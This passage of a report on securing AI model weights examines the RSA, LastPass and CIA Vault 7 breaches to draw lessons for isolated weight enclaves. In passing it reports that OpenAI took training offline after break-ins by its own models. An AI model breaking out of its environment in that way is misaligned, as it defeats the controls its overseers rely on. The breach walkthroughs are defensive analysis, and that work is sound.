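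Data is the hardest input to keep clean because a lab has to keep importing it. Thiergart and colleagues require all external data to wait in a physically separate staging area. Automated detectors scan it for content designed to corrupt training or manipulate a model, and people review what the detectors flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The outer boundary is therefore much more reliable against remote intruders than against malicious data.

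### Training one model in several buildings

Each Weight Enclave must fit within a single building. A lab can have several, but no network may connect them directly, and any transfer too large for the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Moving a finished model this way is slow but feasible, since someone only has to carry a drive once per copy.

Training is much harder. When many accelerators train one model together, they regularly exchange gradients, the adjustments that each group has calculated for the weights. A full set of gradients has one value for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. A limit on outgoing data that stops a thief from sending out the weights will therefore also stop one building from sending its gradients to another, unless the lab can compress the gradients enormously.

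The draft offers one speculative way around this, in which sites doing reinforcement learning exchange gradients once a day on physical media. Groups of accelerators normally exchange them at every training step. If a step takes one minute, each site would complete 1,440 steps between exchanges, and the sites' copies of the model would diverge. The draft acknowledges that training across sites may prove infeasible or need very different methods.

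How much the one-building rule restricts a lab depends on how its computing is distributed. If one data center is big enough for the largest training run, the rule has little effect, and the lab can use its other sites for inference or for training separate models. OpenAI and Anthropic both have capacity spread over several providers. If either needed to combine sites to train a single model, the rule would limit that model's size.

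The rule exists because the authors aren't sure that anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the strongest states, even with several approved encryption devices in a row. They ask for evidence on this and say it could change the requirement. They still allow encrypted links between sites for the rest of the network, including research code, which they also want to protect. They evidently accept a risk for code that they don't accept for weights in bulk.

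The draft ranks two other uncertainties alongside this one: whether anyone can build reliable detectors for malicious data, and whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. The proposed checks are modeled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, but a company can use only information it may lawfully obtain. According to the draft, labs may need the government's help, through classified contracts or new legal powers.

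An appendix leaves further design choices open, including the bandwidth limit and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It also raises doubts about the value of a company certifying its own secure rooms, which the lab's security officer would approve under the current draft. The answers could make the finished standard considerably stronger or weaker than the draft.

### Whether laboratories would accept the isolation

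Senior security staff from the leading labs contributed to the draft. The acknowledgments include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who heads security at OpenAI, and Vijay Bolina, who formerly headed it at Google DeepMind. According to the draft, being listed does not necessarily mean that a person endorses the whole document. It also does not commit any company to building such a network.

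Outsiders have doubted that labs would go this far. One former security professional, arguing online about RAND's version of SL5, called the isolation requirement alone a non-starter. In this person's experience, organizations asked what a certain level of assurance would require, refused to do it, and then adopted a much weaker substitute that they treated as equivalent. The critic saw the start of this pattern in RAND's wording, which permits a few external connections to its "completely isolated" network for critical production uses. They also doubted that any measures could protect a file in daily use from a top-priority state operation for two years.

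RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Events in 2026 give both sides some support. OpenAI took frontier training off the live internet, but it did so under pressure from break-ins by its own models, and in October Anthropic's isolated environments were still prototypes. Disconnecting a training cluster is also a smaller change than asking every researcher who uses the best model to work in a windowless room without a phone.

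The Task Force responds that labs need only prepare now and can decide later. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but the six-month activation depends on buildings, chips and vetted staff that a lab would have to start paying for years earlier, before it knew whether it would need them.

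## RSA, 2011: the theft of the SecurID seeds

Every enclave that still serves users keeps a few connections open. In March 2011, intruders used a connection of this kind to steal data behind SecurID from RSA, an American security company then owned by EMC. SecurID login tokens brought in a little over half of RSA's business, and governments, banks and defense contractors relied on them.

The fullest account is Andy Greenberg's article in Wired, published in May 2021 after the ten-year nondisclosure agreements of RSA's staff had expired. He also contributed to a two-part podcast, beginning with Malicious Life's *Season 3 / Episode 116*, in which two former RSA executives tell their version. These accounts are memories from ten years later, and they conflict in places with each other and with RSA's statements in 2011.

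### What the seeds were

A SecurID token is usually a key fob with a small screen showing a numeric code that changes every minute or so. The token calculates each code from the current time and a seed, a secret 128-bit number stored inside it. The customer's login server holds a copy of the seed and does the same calculation. If the codes match, the server accepts that the user has the token. According to Sophos' *RSA compromise*, a match shows only that the user knows the seed and the algorithm. RSA had shared the algorithm with many partners, so security depended on keeping the seeds secret.

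RSA programmed the seeds into the tokens and kept a database of them. Each batch of tokens came with a seed file for the customer to load into the login server, as llmora explains in *RSA SecurID hardware token reverse engineering*. More than 25,000 organizations had about 40 million tokens as of 2009, according to eWeek's *RSA Warns SecurID Customers of Data Breach*. Anyone with a copy of RSA's database could calculate valid codes for all of these tokens without accessing a customer's network.

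The thief would still have to find out which seed belonged to which user, but could do so by intercepting two of the user's codes. A six-digit code matches only about one seed in a million, so the first would narrow 40 million seeds to around 40, and the second would almost certainly identify the right one. Many customers also required a personal PIN, which a thief could get with a fake login page. RSA told customers on March 17 that the stolen information did not enable a "successful direct attack" on them but could weaken their logins as part of a broader attack.

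### From a spreadsheet to the seed warehouse

The intruders got into RSA with an e-mail about a recruitment plan. Rashid (2011), in *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*, reports that only four employees received it. The mail system put it in the junk folder, but one of the four opened it and its attached spreadsheet, which exploited a flaw in Flash that Adobe had not yet fixed. The intruders could then control that computer remotely and, as F-Secure noted, access every network drive its user could. In Malicious Life's *Season 3 / Episode 117*, Sam Curry, a senior RSA executive at the time, adds that they had first broken into a less well-defended human resources partner.

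The attackers then collected credentials and used the accounts of ordinary employees and IT staff to gain privileged access, according to eWeek's *RSA's SecurID Breach Started with Phishing Email* (2011), which is based on a call between RSA and security analysts. They also knew how RSA named its computers, which helped their traffic look legitimate, according to eWeek's *RSA Blames SecurID Breach on Two Attacker Groups, Unnamed Country* (2011). They still did not have the seeds, which were on a separate server that RSA staff called the seed warehouse.

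RSA executives told Greenberg that an air gap protected the part of the network where the company manufactured tokens. But Todd Leetham, who investigated the intrusion for RSA, told him that one server on the internet-connected network could reach the warehouse through a firewall that allowed no other connection. Every 15 minutes it fetched some seeds, which RSA encrypted, wrote to a CD and sent to the customer who had bought the matching tokens. RSA could not easily do without the link, because a customer's login server was useless until it had the seeds.

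The intruders took over that server. The logs Leetham examined showed thousands of requests per second where he expected one connection every 15 minutes. Three other compromised servers were collecting the seeds by relaying their requests through the permitted machine. On this account, the firewall worked as RSA had configured it. It allowed the requests because they came from the permitted machine, and it did not check how much that machine requested or whether any customer had placed an order.

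The evidence for the link is mainly Leetham's recollection, and RSA did not mention it in its March 2011 letter. It fits the general description that RSA's Uri Rivner gave soon after the theft. In the press report *'Tricked' RSA Worker Opened Backdoor to APT Attack*, he describes intruders who gained access to staging servers at "key aggregation points", then moved data there from the servers they were interested in.

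### What the defenders saw

According to Greenberg, the first clue was a login from a computer that the account's owner did not normally use. An administrator insisted that something was wrong, and RSA's investigators followed the intruders from machine to machine for days. The podcast's account starts later, on the evening of Monday, March 14, when an employee noticed a suspicious stream of outgoing data and shut down production. RSA was not sure until Wednesday that it had been breached, and it announced the breach on Thursday, about 21 hours after deciding to do so.

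Unlike most breach victims, RSA detected the theft on its own. *Written Testimony* (Coviello, 2011), submitted to a congressional committee by RSA's executive chairman, cited Verizon's finding that a third party had alerted the victim in 86% of the breaches it studied. RSA credited the detection to NetWitness, a system that records and analyzes network traffic. Avivah Litan, a Gartner analyst who had been on the call, told eWeek that the warnings had evidently not been strong enough to make anyone stop the attack immediately. RSA was vague about how long the intruders had been inside. Another analyst on the call thought several months likely, which would mean that the defenders detected the attack only in its short, noisy phase, after a long quiet phase they had missed.

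The conspicuous phase of the attack was very short. The intruders compressed the data into password-protected archives and, as Virus Bulletin's *RSA gives insight into anatomy of attack on its systems* (2011) reports, sent them by an ordinary file-transfer protocol to a compromised server outside the company. They then retrieved the archives and deleted them from the server. Greenberg writes that Leetham got into the server while the files were still there, but they disappeared seconds before he entered the command to delete them.

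RSA also had a tool that should have stopped encrypted data from leaving. Dave Castignola, the other executive in the podcast, says the intruders had corrupted it. The tool was evidently within their reach, so it did not meet RAND's test for an independent layer.

Curry says RSA was about to expel a group it had been watching when it discovered a second, more skilled one. At its 2011 conference, RSA said the two had cooperated, but Curry now says the second had hacked the first. RSA attributed both to one unnamed state. Graham Cluley of the security firm Sophos was not convinced that a state had to be involved. If RSA was right, the breach was a targeted state operation, which Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover.

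### How much they got

Leetham concluded that the intruders had reassembled what looked like the whole seed database on the outside server, but Castignola and Curry say the shutdown interrupted the transfer about halfway.

Curry goes further and doubts that the theft mattered. He says the seeds were encrypted and the thieves never got the key. Intruders tried again five weeks after the first attack but failed because RSA's systems were still shut down. RSA first assumed they wanted the other half of the file, but in October 2011 it found evidence that they had probably come for the key. Curry infers that the first theft was "probably a non-event."

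The statements from 2011 are hard to reconcile with this. IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) quotes Coviello's letter of June 6, which says RSA had confirmed that data taken in March served "as an element of an attempted broader attack" on the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. In October, the month of Curry's discovery, Coviello told Congress that there had been indications of one such use. Greenberg's description of the link also suggests that RSA encrypted seeds for customers after the seeds had left the warehouse, in which case the permitted server would have handled them in readable form. Curry had reason to defend RSA's record, and when the podcast came out he was chief security officer of Cybereason, which produces it. He was there in 2011, but neither he nor RSA has published the evidence from October. The Lockheed finding is better supported than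 Curry's, though it doesn't establish exactly what the attackers used.

Lockheed Martin (2011) said it detected the attack of May 21 "almost immediately" and lost no customer, program or employee data. Its statement did not mention RSA, but Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* reports that both companies confirmed the connection in June. If Lockheed's account is complete, its other defenses protected its data after one login factor had failed.

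The attack came 65 days after RSA's announcement. RSA did not offer to replace tokens, which would make their stolen seeds useless, until June 6. Before that, customers had mostly general advice, such as stricter PINs and closer monitoring. Security expert Bruce Schneier had pointed out in March, in *RSA Security, Inc Hacked*, that the fobs could not be updated and that RSA would have to replace them if the thieves had compromised SecurID. By the time RSA made the offer, its gross margin had fallen from 67.6 to 54.1 percent, according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011).

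### The seed warehouse as a checkpoint store

RSA's warehouse was laid out much like a weight enclave, with one boundary around a guarded store and a narrow opening for legitimate work. Its contents differed from model weights in ways that change which defenses would help.

| | RSA's seed warehouse | A lab's checkpoint store |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the secret | About 640 megabytes for 40 million bare seeds | Up to several terabytes |
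| Permitted way out | One server that fetched seeds for customers | Machines that train or run the model, and transfers to other clusters |
| What one legitimate request needs | The seeds for a few orders | Usually the complete model |
| Value of a partial copy | Every seed works without the others | Little until the thief has most of the file |
| Time to notice the theft | Possibly minutes | Hours to months, if the lab caps outgoing data |
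| Remedy afterward | Replace the tokens | None |

A lab has two advantages over RSA, since a weight file is larger than the seed database and a partial copy is less useful to a thief. RSA detected the theft in progress and, according to its executives, stopped it halfway, but half the database still covered millions of tokens. A lab that stops the theft of a weight file at the same point has probably kept the model from the thief for now. If the lab fails to stop the theft, though, it has no equivalent of the replacement tokens that RSA offered after almost twelve weeks.

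A bandwidth cap at RSA's outer edge would have changed very little. At 10 megabits per second, 640 megabytes would leave in under nine minutes, while the illustrative weight file would take more than two weeks. Blocking outbound traffic by default would have been more useful, because the intruders sent the archives to a machine at a hosting provider that RSA had no reason to approve. With that block in place, they would have needed an approved destination that they could also read from.

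A rate limit on the link itself would probably have helped most. If RSA sold 10 million tokens a year, it would have needed to fetch about 285 seeds every 15 minutes. A device that never released more than that would have taken four years to release 40 million. Even with a tenfold margin for busy periods, the theft would have taken about five months. The surge from one connection every 15 minutes to thousands of requests per second should also have been easy to detect. Shortly after the breach, Wanner, of the SANS Internet Storm Center, recommended recording what normal network traffic looks like so that defenders can investigate deviations.

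This remedy is harder to apply to weights. A training job loads the whole checkpoint, so counting the files or bytes requested from the store can't distinguish a thief's first request from a researcher's. The lab has to put its limit further out, at a boundary around the machines that are allowed to read the weights. RSA's permitted server was outside such a boundary, on the connected corporate network. A lab would repeat the mistake if it let a backup or file-conversion server on the research cluster fetch checkpoints from the enclave, because an intruder would then only have to take over that server.

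RSA could also have cut the link and carried the seeds across by hand. Good Enough Security's *RSA SecurID debacle why it happened* (2011), a blog post that speculates about RSA's setup, suggests that the main drawback would have been extra work for staff, who would have had to transfer the keys for every order. The blogger guessed that the designers thought this work unjustified because they assumed an attacker would need physical access to a computer on the network. Without the link, intruders on the corporate network could still have stolen the seeds for new orders as they passed through, but they could not have requested the millions of others.

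Most of those seeds did not need to be online. According to Greenberg, RSA kept them in the warehouse after shipping the CDs, as a backup for customers whose copy failed. It could have moved them to offline storage, retrieved a customer's seeds on the rare occasions when one asked, and kept the link for new orders. A lab can do the same with checkpoints no one is using, but not with the model its researchers and customers use every day.

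## LastPass, 2022: from an engineer's home computer to the vault backups

In August 2022, an intruder reached the backups of LastPass, a password manager with millions of users, through an engineer who had permission to open them. RSA's intruders had similarly used a server that was allowed to fetch the seeds. LastPass keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault, so its backups held the logins of many people and companies in one place.

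Most of the public evidence comes from LastPass itself, which issued notices between August 2022 and March 2023 and later answered questions from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The fullest account is the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), which fined the company's British arm £1,228,283.

### Three secrets for one backup

LastPass ran its live service from its own data centers and backed up the database to storage buckets in Amazon's cloud. Reading a backup required three secrets.

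| Secret | Purpose | Where LastPass kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage key | Decrypts the files in the bucket | In a source code repository, in encrypted form |
| Decryption key | Unlocks the storage key | In the work vaults of four senior engineers |
| Access key | Gives entry to the bucket | In the work vault of at least one of those four |

LastPass used its own product for its employees' work passwords, and its engineers stored the keys there. There were three keys, but an intruder who had the storage key from the code repository needed only to open the right engineer's vault to get the other two.

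### A company laptop, then a home computer

The first intrusion began on a software developer's company laptop. The intruder waited until the developer had logged in with multifactor authentication, then impersonated him, using a commercial VPN to hide the connection's origin. Investigators never found out how the intruder had taken over the laptop, partly because a scheduled operating system upgrade happened at the same time. LastPass put the activity at four days. It ended after an alert on August 11, when the intruder tried commands that the developer's account had no permission to use.

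In those four days the intruder copied internal documentation and 14 of about 200 source code repositories. Some of the code contained readable LastPass credentials, and some contained encrypted ones, including the storage key. LastPass destroyed and rebuilt the development environment and replaced the readable credentials first. It considered the storage key safe because the means of decrypting it were stored elsewhere.

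On August 12, the day LastPass opened its formal investigation, an intruder took over the home desktop of one of the four engineers. The engineer had installed a version of Plex, a media streaming program, with a known serious flaw. The intruder used the flaw to install software that recorded keystrokes and captured the engineer's master password. LastPass had encouraged employees to link their personal and work vaults, so the same password opened both. The work vault also required a second factor, which the intruder bypassed with a copied cookie, a small file that marks a browser as already trusted.

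LastPass says that the intruder used information from the first intrusion to choose targets. Cybersecurity Dive reports that information from another company's breach also helped. The two intrusions started so close together that LastPass had little time to learn from the first. The ICO saw no proof that the same person or group carried out both, although LastPass treats them as one operation.

LastPass replaced its access keys between August 16 and 18 as a precaution, but the intruder could still open the vault where the engineer evidently stored the new key. The intruder logged in to the vault on August 19, 20 and 22, exported its contents on the 20th, and copied backups from August 19 to September 22. LastPass also replaced the storage key during the six-week rebuild, though it still believed the old one was safe. This may have ended the copying, which stopped exactly six weeks after the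 first alert, but the ICO doesn't link the two events.

The backups included customers' names, billing and email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses they had connected from. They also included the vaults, in which website addresses were readable but usernames, passwords and notes were encrypted. According to *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023), the intruder also took a database of authenticator seeds, the same kind of secret stolen from RSA. LastPass had encrypted that database and stored the key separately, but the intruder had stolen the key too. The intruder also took encrypted backups and an encryption key from GoTo, an affiliate that shared the storage.

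### Why separate networks did not help

In his *Notice of Security Incident* (2022), LastPass chief executive Toubba told customers on September 15 that the development environment was "physically separated" from production and had no direct connection to it. In December he said the cloud storage was also physically separate from production. Both statements may well be true, but the attacker was still copying the backups when he made the first.

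The intruder took an encrypted key and some information from the development environment, and two more keys from an engineer's home in the United States. He used all three keys on a cloud service that anyone on the internet could contact, so the attack didn't need a connection between the networks. LastPass had separated its networks, but four people were allowed to cross that boundary and could do so from their own computers.

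LastPass guarded its network more strictly than the keys. Employees needed a company laptop, the company's VPN and a second factor to reach the internal network from outside, but they could open a work vault in a web browser on a personal computer. LastPass therefore did not check the device in the one place where doing so would have protected the backups. A lab could make the same mistake if it admitted only approved machines to its enclave but let engineers keep the storage credentials in a password manager they could open at home.

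When the ICO (2025) announced the fine, it advised other organizations to restrict access to specific user groups where they identify a risk. LastPass had already limited the decryption key to four people, far fewer than the 20 whom RAND would allow to copy weights. A small group leaves fewer computers to protect, but it also gives an intruder who can learn the names a short list of targets, and the LastPass intruder needed to compromise only one of them.

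### Nearly eleven weeks with valid credentials

LastPass saw no sign of the intruder after October 26, 75 days after the takeover of the home computer. In an advisory quoted by MakeUseOf, it said that the use of valid credentials "initially made it difficult for investigators" to tell the intruder's activity from legitimate work. The intruder read files from the storage service with the right keys, just as an authorized user would.

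In both intrusions, Amazon's monitoring raised an alert only when the intruder tried something outside the account's normal activity. The intruder copied the backups for five weeks without triggering one. The first alert of the second intrusion came on October 15, more than three weeks after the copying had ended, so even a quick response could not have saved the backups. It went to a mailing list of GoTo staff and one LastPass employee because the two companies were still separating, and the recipients were unsure who should deal with it. LastPass's security team heard about the alert on November 2.

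An alarm based on volume might have worked better, because companies rarely restore a full backup and a large read should stand out, as the surge of requests did at RSA. A lab couldn't rely on such an alarm for a checkpoint in daily use, but it could use one for archived checkpoints, which nobody should be reading in an ordinary week.

### The lock that no employee could open

LastPass never had the keys to the encrypted parts of the vaults, because a customer's device derives the key from the master password and LastPass stores neither. Toubba wrote in December 2022 that guessing a master password would take "millions of years" if the customer had followed the default settings, but he admitted that weaker passwords would need far fewer attempts. The thieves could keep guessing on their own machines for as long as they liked.

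Thieves probably cracked some of the stolen vaults. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Trace $35m in Stolen Crypto to LastPass Breach*, the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs estimated that around 30 million vaults were exposed. It linked cracked vaults to about $28 million in cryptocurrency thefts in 2024 and early 2025, and another $7 million in September 2025. The evidence is circumstantial, since TRM said in a statement reprinted in TechRadar's *Historic LastPass breach enabling cryptocurrency theft, investigation reveals* that it had matched the pattern of thefts to the breach, not to individual LastPass accounts. Other estimates are higher. Protos' *LastPass customer info leaked again after third-party data breach* attributes the theft of $150 million from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, to the same vaults. The ICO, however, had found no evidence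 that anyone had read decrypted vault contents.

Changing a master password does not protect a vault copy that a thief already has, so customers had to replace the passwords inside the vault and move their cryptocurrency to new wallets. Infosecurity Magazine nonetheless blames customers who failed to change their master passwords.

By RAND's test, the master password was the only independent layer, since an intruder could compromise every LastPass employee without learning it. It still protects customers who chose a strong password. Model weights have no equivalent layer, so a thief who got a lab's backup and its keys, as happened at LastPass, could use the model immediately.

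### Which controls would have broken the chain

A rule that employees may open work vaults only on company-managed computers would have stopped this attack, because an approved machine would not have had Plex on it. The ICO concluded that such a rule would have greatly reduced the risk but not removed it, and pointed out that the first intrusion had begun on a company-issued laptop. The system would also need to recognize approved machines by something harder to copy than a cookie. The rule would protect only the vault, because exported keys work from any computer unless the storage service makes its own checks. LastPass has since forbidden staff to do company business on personal devices, and it finished issuing company phones to all employees at the end of 2024.

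The ICO also criticized the linked vaults. With separate passwords, the intruder would have had to stay hidden on the home computer until the engineer opened his work vault there. That would have delayed the intruder somewhat, but the engineer did use that computer for work.

Expiring grants, of the kind OpenAI built for its research clusters, would have shortened the five weeks of copying. LastPass in effect expired access once when it replaced the access keys in mid-August, but the intruder still began copying backups on the 19th. Requiring a new request and a stated reason for each grant would have made it harder to renew access unnoticed, but an intruder could still have waited for the engineer's next legitimate grant and used it. At 1 gigabit per second, an intruder could copy 3.6 terabytes during an eight-hour grant, almost twice the size of the 2-terabyte weight file in the earlier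 examples. LastPass hasn't published the size of its backups, so outsiders can't calculate how many such grants the intruder would have needed.

Any one of the four engineers could open the backups alone. If LastPass had required a second engineer's approval for each read, the intruder would have had to compromise that engineer too or invent a convincing reason, and the request might have alerted a colleague. The storage service has to enforce the approval, because if approval is needed only to open the vault entry, the engineer obtains the key once and anyone with a copy can then use it freely. Approval also fails if the colleague agrees to a plausible request without checking it. More simply, LastPass could have given the decryption key and the access key to different people, so that no single vault contained both.

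LastPass could also have set the buckets to refuse requests from outside its own network. The exported keys would then have been useless on the intruder's computer until he got onto the internal network, which required a company laptop. The compromise of a developer's laptop in the first intrusion shows that this was possible. Address rules are awkward for backups because a company needs its backups most when it loses its data centers, and requests may then have to come from somewhere new. LastPass would have needed an emergency exception, which would have become a target, and it would have had to keep the four engineers from editing the list of addresses.

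If the keys had been held in a hardware module or key management service that did not allow export, the vault export of August 20 would have been much less useful. Engineers would have had permission to request decryption but no key to store in a vault. The intruder could still have made requests as the engineer, but he would have needed that access for as long as the copying lasted, and each request could have left a record. A stricter design releases keys only to attested hardware running approved code, so no employee's login is enough, but attackers then have reason to target the people who approve the code.

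LastPass could also have let its backup job write to the bucket but not read from it, and kept the read keys offline in the custody of two people. This would have had little effect on daily work, because a backup job has to write every day but nobody has to read from the bucket except to test or restore a backup. Restoring the service after a disaster would have taken longer. A lab can do the same for archived checkpoints by letting the training cluster deposit copies that it cannot read back.

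## The CIA, 2016: an insider on an isolated network

Unlike the LastPass intruder, who had to work inward from the internet, the man who took the CIA's hacking tools in April 2016 was an insider. He worked on a network with no internet connection and had been one of its administrators until days before the theft. WikiLeaks began publishing the material on March 7, 2017, under the name Vault 7.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) contains the agency's own findings. A redacted excerpt became public in 2020 after being used as evidence in a court case over the stolen tools, according to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Most of the other information comes from the prosecution of Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer who denied the theft. In March 2020, a first jury convicted him only of contempt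 of court and false statements. A second jury convicted him of espionage and computer hacking in July 2022, and the judge upheld most of that verdict a year later, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). Fortune (2024) reports that he was sentenced to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak but also for possessing child sexual abuse images.

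### A closed network with partitions

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence wrote its tools on a development network called DevLAN. Patrick Leedom, the prosecution's forensic expert, described it in the transcript of *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (S.D.N.Y. 2022). Cables connected all the machines, and there was no wireless access or route to the internet. About 180 people had accounts and shared a wiki for documents and a repository for code. DevLAN had a narrow link to one other internal network through a server behind firewalls, which carried bug reports from the CIA staff who used the tools.

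The network also had partitions. Ordinary users could open only what their groups permitted. Finished tools went into a protected folder called Gold, and nightly backups went to a separate storage area that ordinary users could not see. At the first trial, *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2020), a developer who testified as Jeremy Weber said that Schulte had access to all the material WikiLeaks later published, but not everyone in the group did. The partitions limited developers much more than administrators. Schulte had been an administrator of both the shared services and the servers they ran on, which in Leedom's words gave him "pretty much" full control of those servers.

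### Rights that outlived their removal

In March 2016, managers moved Schulte to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. In April he used his administrator rights to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. Weber spotted the change in log files and reported it. Management then transferred the developers' administrator rights to another division and gave Schulte a warning.

Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one server before he lost his rights, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*). On April 20, after other developers had left the office, he used that session to return a service to a saved state from before the administrators changed its passwords, so his old rights worked again. The service could reach the backup area, which held copies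 from every service. He copied backups, returned the service to its current state and deleted hundreds of log files. Leedom said the service was in the older state for a little over an hour.

The air gap did not prevent any of these steps, because they all took place on one side of it. The intruder in the earlier examples has to cross several boundaries between a laptop and the checkpoint store, and each gives defenders a chance to stop him, but Schulte started at the last one. The password change did not stop him either, because anyone who controls the server a service runs on can replace the service's list of administrators.

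The managers had also removed his rights in stages. *What Is the Root User?* (2020), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, describes the prosecution's theory that he acted on the day his unit announced it would soon move the last server he still administered. Anthropic's rule that privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour would limit how long a forgotten session lasts, provided that the person using it cannot change the rule. A lab removing an administrator from its enclave would need to end his sessions, replace the shared secrets he knows and move every server at once, before telling him.

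### Eleven months without an alarm

The agency learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, 321 days after April 20. The CIA task force blamed the delay on a lack of activity monitoring and robust server auditing. It added that if a hostile state had taken the data without publishing it, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss."

Because of the same gap, the task force could not say how much was missing. It estimated at least 180 gigabytes and as much as 34 terabytes. If Schulte copied everything during the hour that Leedom described, over an office network running at 1 gigabit per second, he could have taken about 450 gigabytes. Copying 34 terabytes would have taken more than three days. Those assumptions favor the lower end of the range, though he might have copied other data at other times without leaving a record.

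The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder. It reasoned that the folder was better protected, that its several terabytes were harder to export, and that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when Gold held newer, more usable ones. The first two reasons support the case for enclaves, since they suggest that an inner partition and the folder's size may have protected the most valuable files even from an administrator. But the task force was inferring what WikiLeaks had from what it chose to publish, and it did not separate the effect of the partition from that of the size.

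Weber found the unauthorized change in mid-April by checking the logs. The logs failed within days, on April 20, because Schulte could delete the records of his own activity. Investigators recovered traces from unused space on the server's disk and from his workstation, enough to build a case but far too late to prevent the leak.

A co-worker may have watched the theft happen. The Register's *Alleged Vault 7 leaker trial finale* (2020) reports that he took a screenshot of activity on the server while the theft was apparently under way and never mentioned it. The CIA later suspended him for not cooperating with investigators. The defense used the episode to cast doubt on the case against Schulte, and the co-worker never publicly explained it.

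### How the files left the building

Prosecutors said Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer, so the files must first have crossed the air gap. The public record is weakest on this step. According to Courthouse News, Schulte said in his 2022 closing argument that his workstation's logs showed no external device and that prosecutors had no theory of which device he used, but the jury convicted him.

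Data could have left DevLAN in several ways. The task force found no effective controls on removable media. emptywheel's *Steve Bellovin Weighs in on the Schulte Mistrial Request* notes that Schulte was able to bring thumb drives into the secure space at least twice. His lawyer, Sabrina Shroff, told the first jury that anyone could connect a DevLAN workstation to the internet by moving a network cable from one computer to another. She was arguing for her client, but if she was right, the air gap at each desk depended on nobody moving the cables.

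Limits on network traffic don't cover copying to a portable drive. An administrator who can plug one into a server inside an enclave could copy the illustrative 2-terabyte weight file in an afternoon. RAND's SL5 limit on the size of storage devices addresses this if guards or locked ports enforce it.

### What the task force found inside the boundary

The CIA task force called day-to-day security practices "woefully lax". The table sets its main findings beside the equivalent measures for a weight enclave.

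| Finding on DevLAN | Why it mattered | Equivalent measure in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Users shared administrator passwords | Taking away one person's account did not take away what he knew, and logs could not always tie an action to a person | Individual logins with physical keys, and approvals that expire |
| Most sensitive tools were not kept apart | One theft could expose many tools | A separate store and access list for each valuable model |
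| No effective control of removable media | The air gap did not stop a person with a drive | Locked ports, searches at the door and small, counted storage devices |
| No activity monitoring and little server auditing | The CIA could not detect the theft or measure it | Logs that go at once to a system the enclave's administrators cannot change |
| Old data stayed available indefinitely | A thief could take years of work in one visit | Unused checkpoints in offline storage |

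The shared passwords attracted the most attention, partly because they were so weak. One consisted of consecutive digits and letters. Weber testified that some passwords existed only because the software required one. The team kept the passwords on a wiki page open to the whole branch. In January 2015 a colleague wondered on the wiki whether the page would give the security office a heart attack, and another replied that only the branch could read it. Two months later Schulte moved the main server's password to a similar page. But emptywheel points out that the prosecution's forensic evidence suggested a different route for the theft, so better passwords alone might not have prevented it.

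The reply about the branch reflects an assumption that zero trust rejects. But Weber said at the 2020 trial that the agency "exists in a world of trust", and that people who cannot share classified information with a colleague cannot do their daily work.

### Rules for people who belong inside

Like DevLAN, an enclave is exposed to insiders, because researchers use its models every day and administrators repair its machines. DevLAN had 180 users, more than three times the 50 people RAND would allow on an isolated network with weights. Vetting staff helps only up to a point, since the SL5 draft models its vetting on US security clearances and Schulte already worked with classified information. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard would not cover an administrator in Schulte's position.

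Partitions inside the enclave would limit what each of these people can reach. A researcher testing one model doesn't need the checkpoints of the others, and the person who maintains the wiki or the job scheduler doesn't need any. DevLAN shows that these rules must also apply to the administrators of the underlying machines. Its backup area had its own access rules, but several services could open it, and each could see the others' backups. If each service could have written its own backups but not read any, as would have helped LastPass, those services would have been much less useful to Schulte.

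Two-person approval would have addressed the theft more directly. Restoring a server to an earlier state and reading a full set of backups are rare operations, so a second person could approve each one without slowing daily work. The approver should come from another team, and the system enforcing this should run on machines that neither person administers. Otherwise an administrator can switch off the check the same way Schulte restored his rights.

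The SL5 draft's rule that two authorized people must always be present might have deterred him from working in an empty office. The rule is weaker than requiring approval, because the second person may be looking at another screen, or may see something odd and keep quiet, as the co-worker with the screenshot did.

Logging would probably have been the easiest thing to improve. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, took documents that his job allowed him to read, so his theft was hard to distinguish from normal work. Schulte's actions were much more unusual. Just after management had taken away his access rights, he restored a server to an earlier state, opened the backups and deleted hundreds of logs in a single evening. If the logs had gone to another team, an alarm on any one of these events could have alerted someone the same night.

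### Speed against security

The CIA task force saw more than negligence in the lax practices. The center was under pressure to meet growing and critical operational needs, and it put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. For years the agency had let such units run their own computer systems outside the main IT department, on the grounds that they needed speed and special functions. The task force accepted that this "shadow IT" often served a valid purpose. It objected that the systems' owners could decide how, or whether, to police themselves, and that no single officer had the power to ensure that every system was secure.

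DevLAN had met all the agency's requirements. Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, concluded that Congress had been wrong to exempt intelligence agencies from basic federal cybersecurity rules. AI labs are in a similar position when they write their own security standards and judge whether they have met them.

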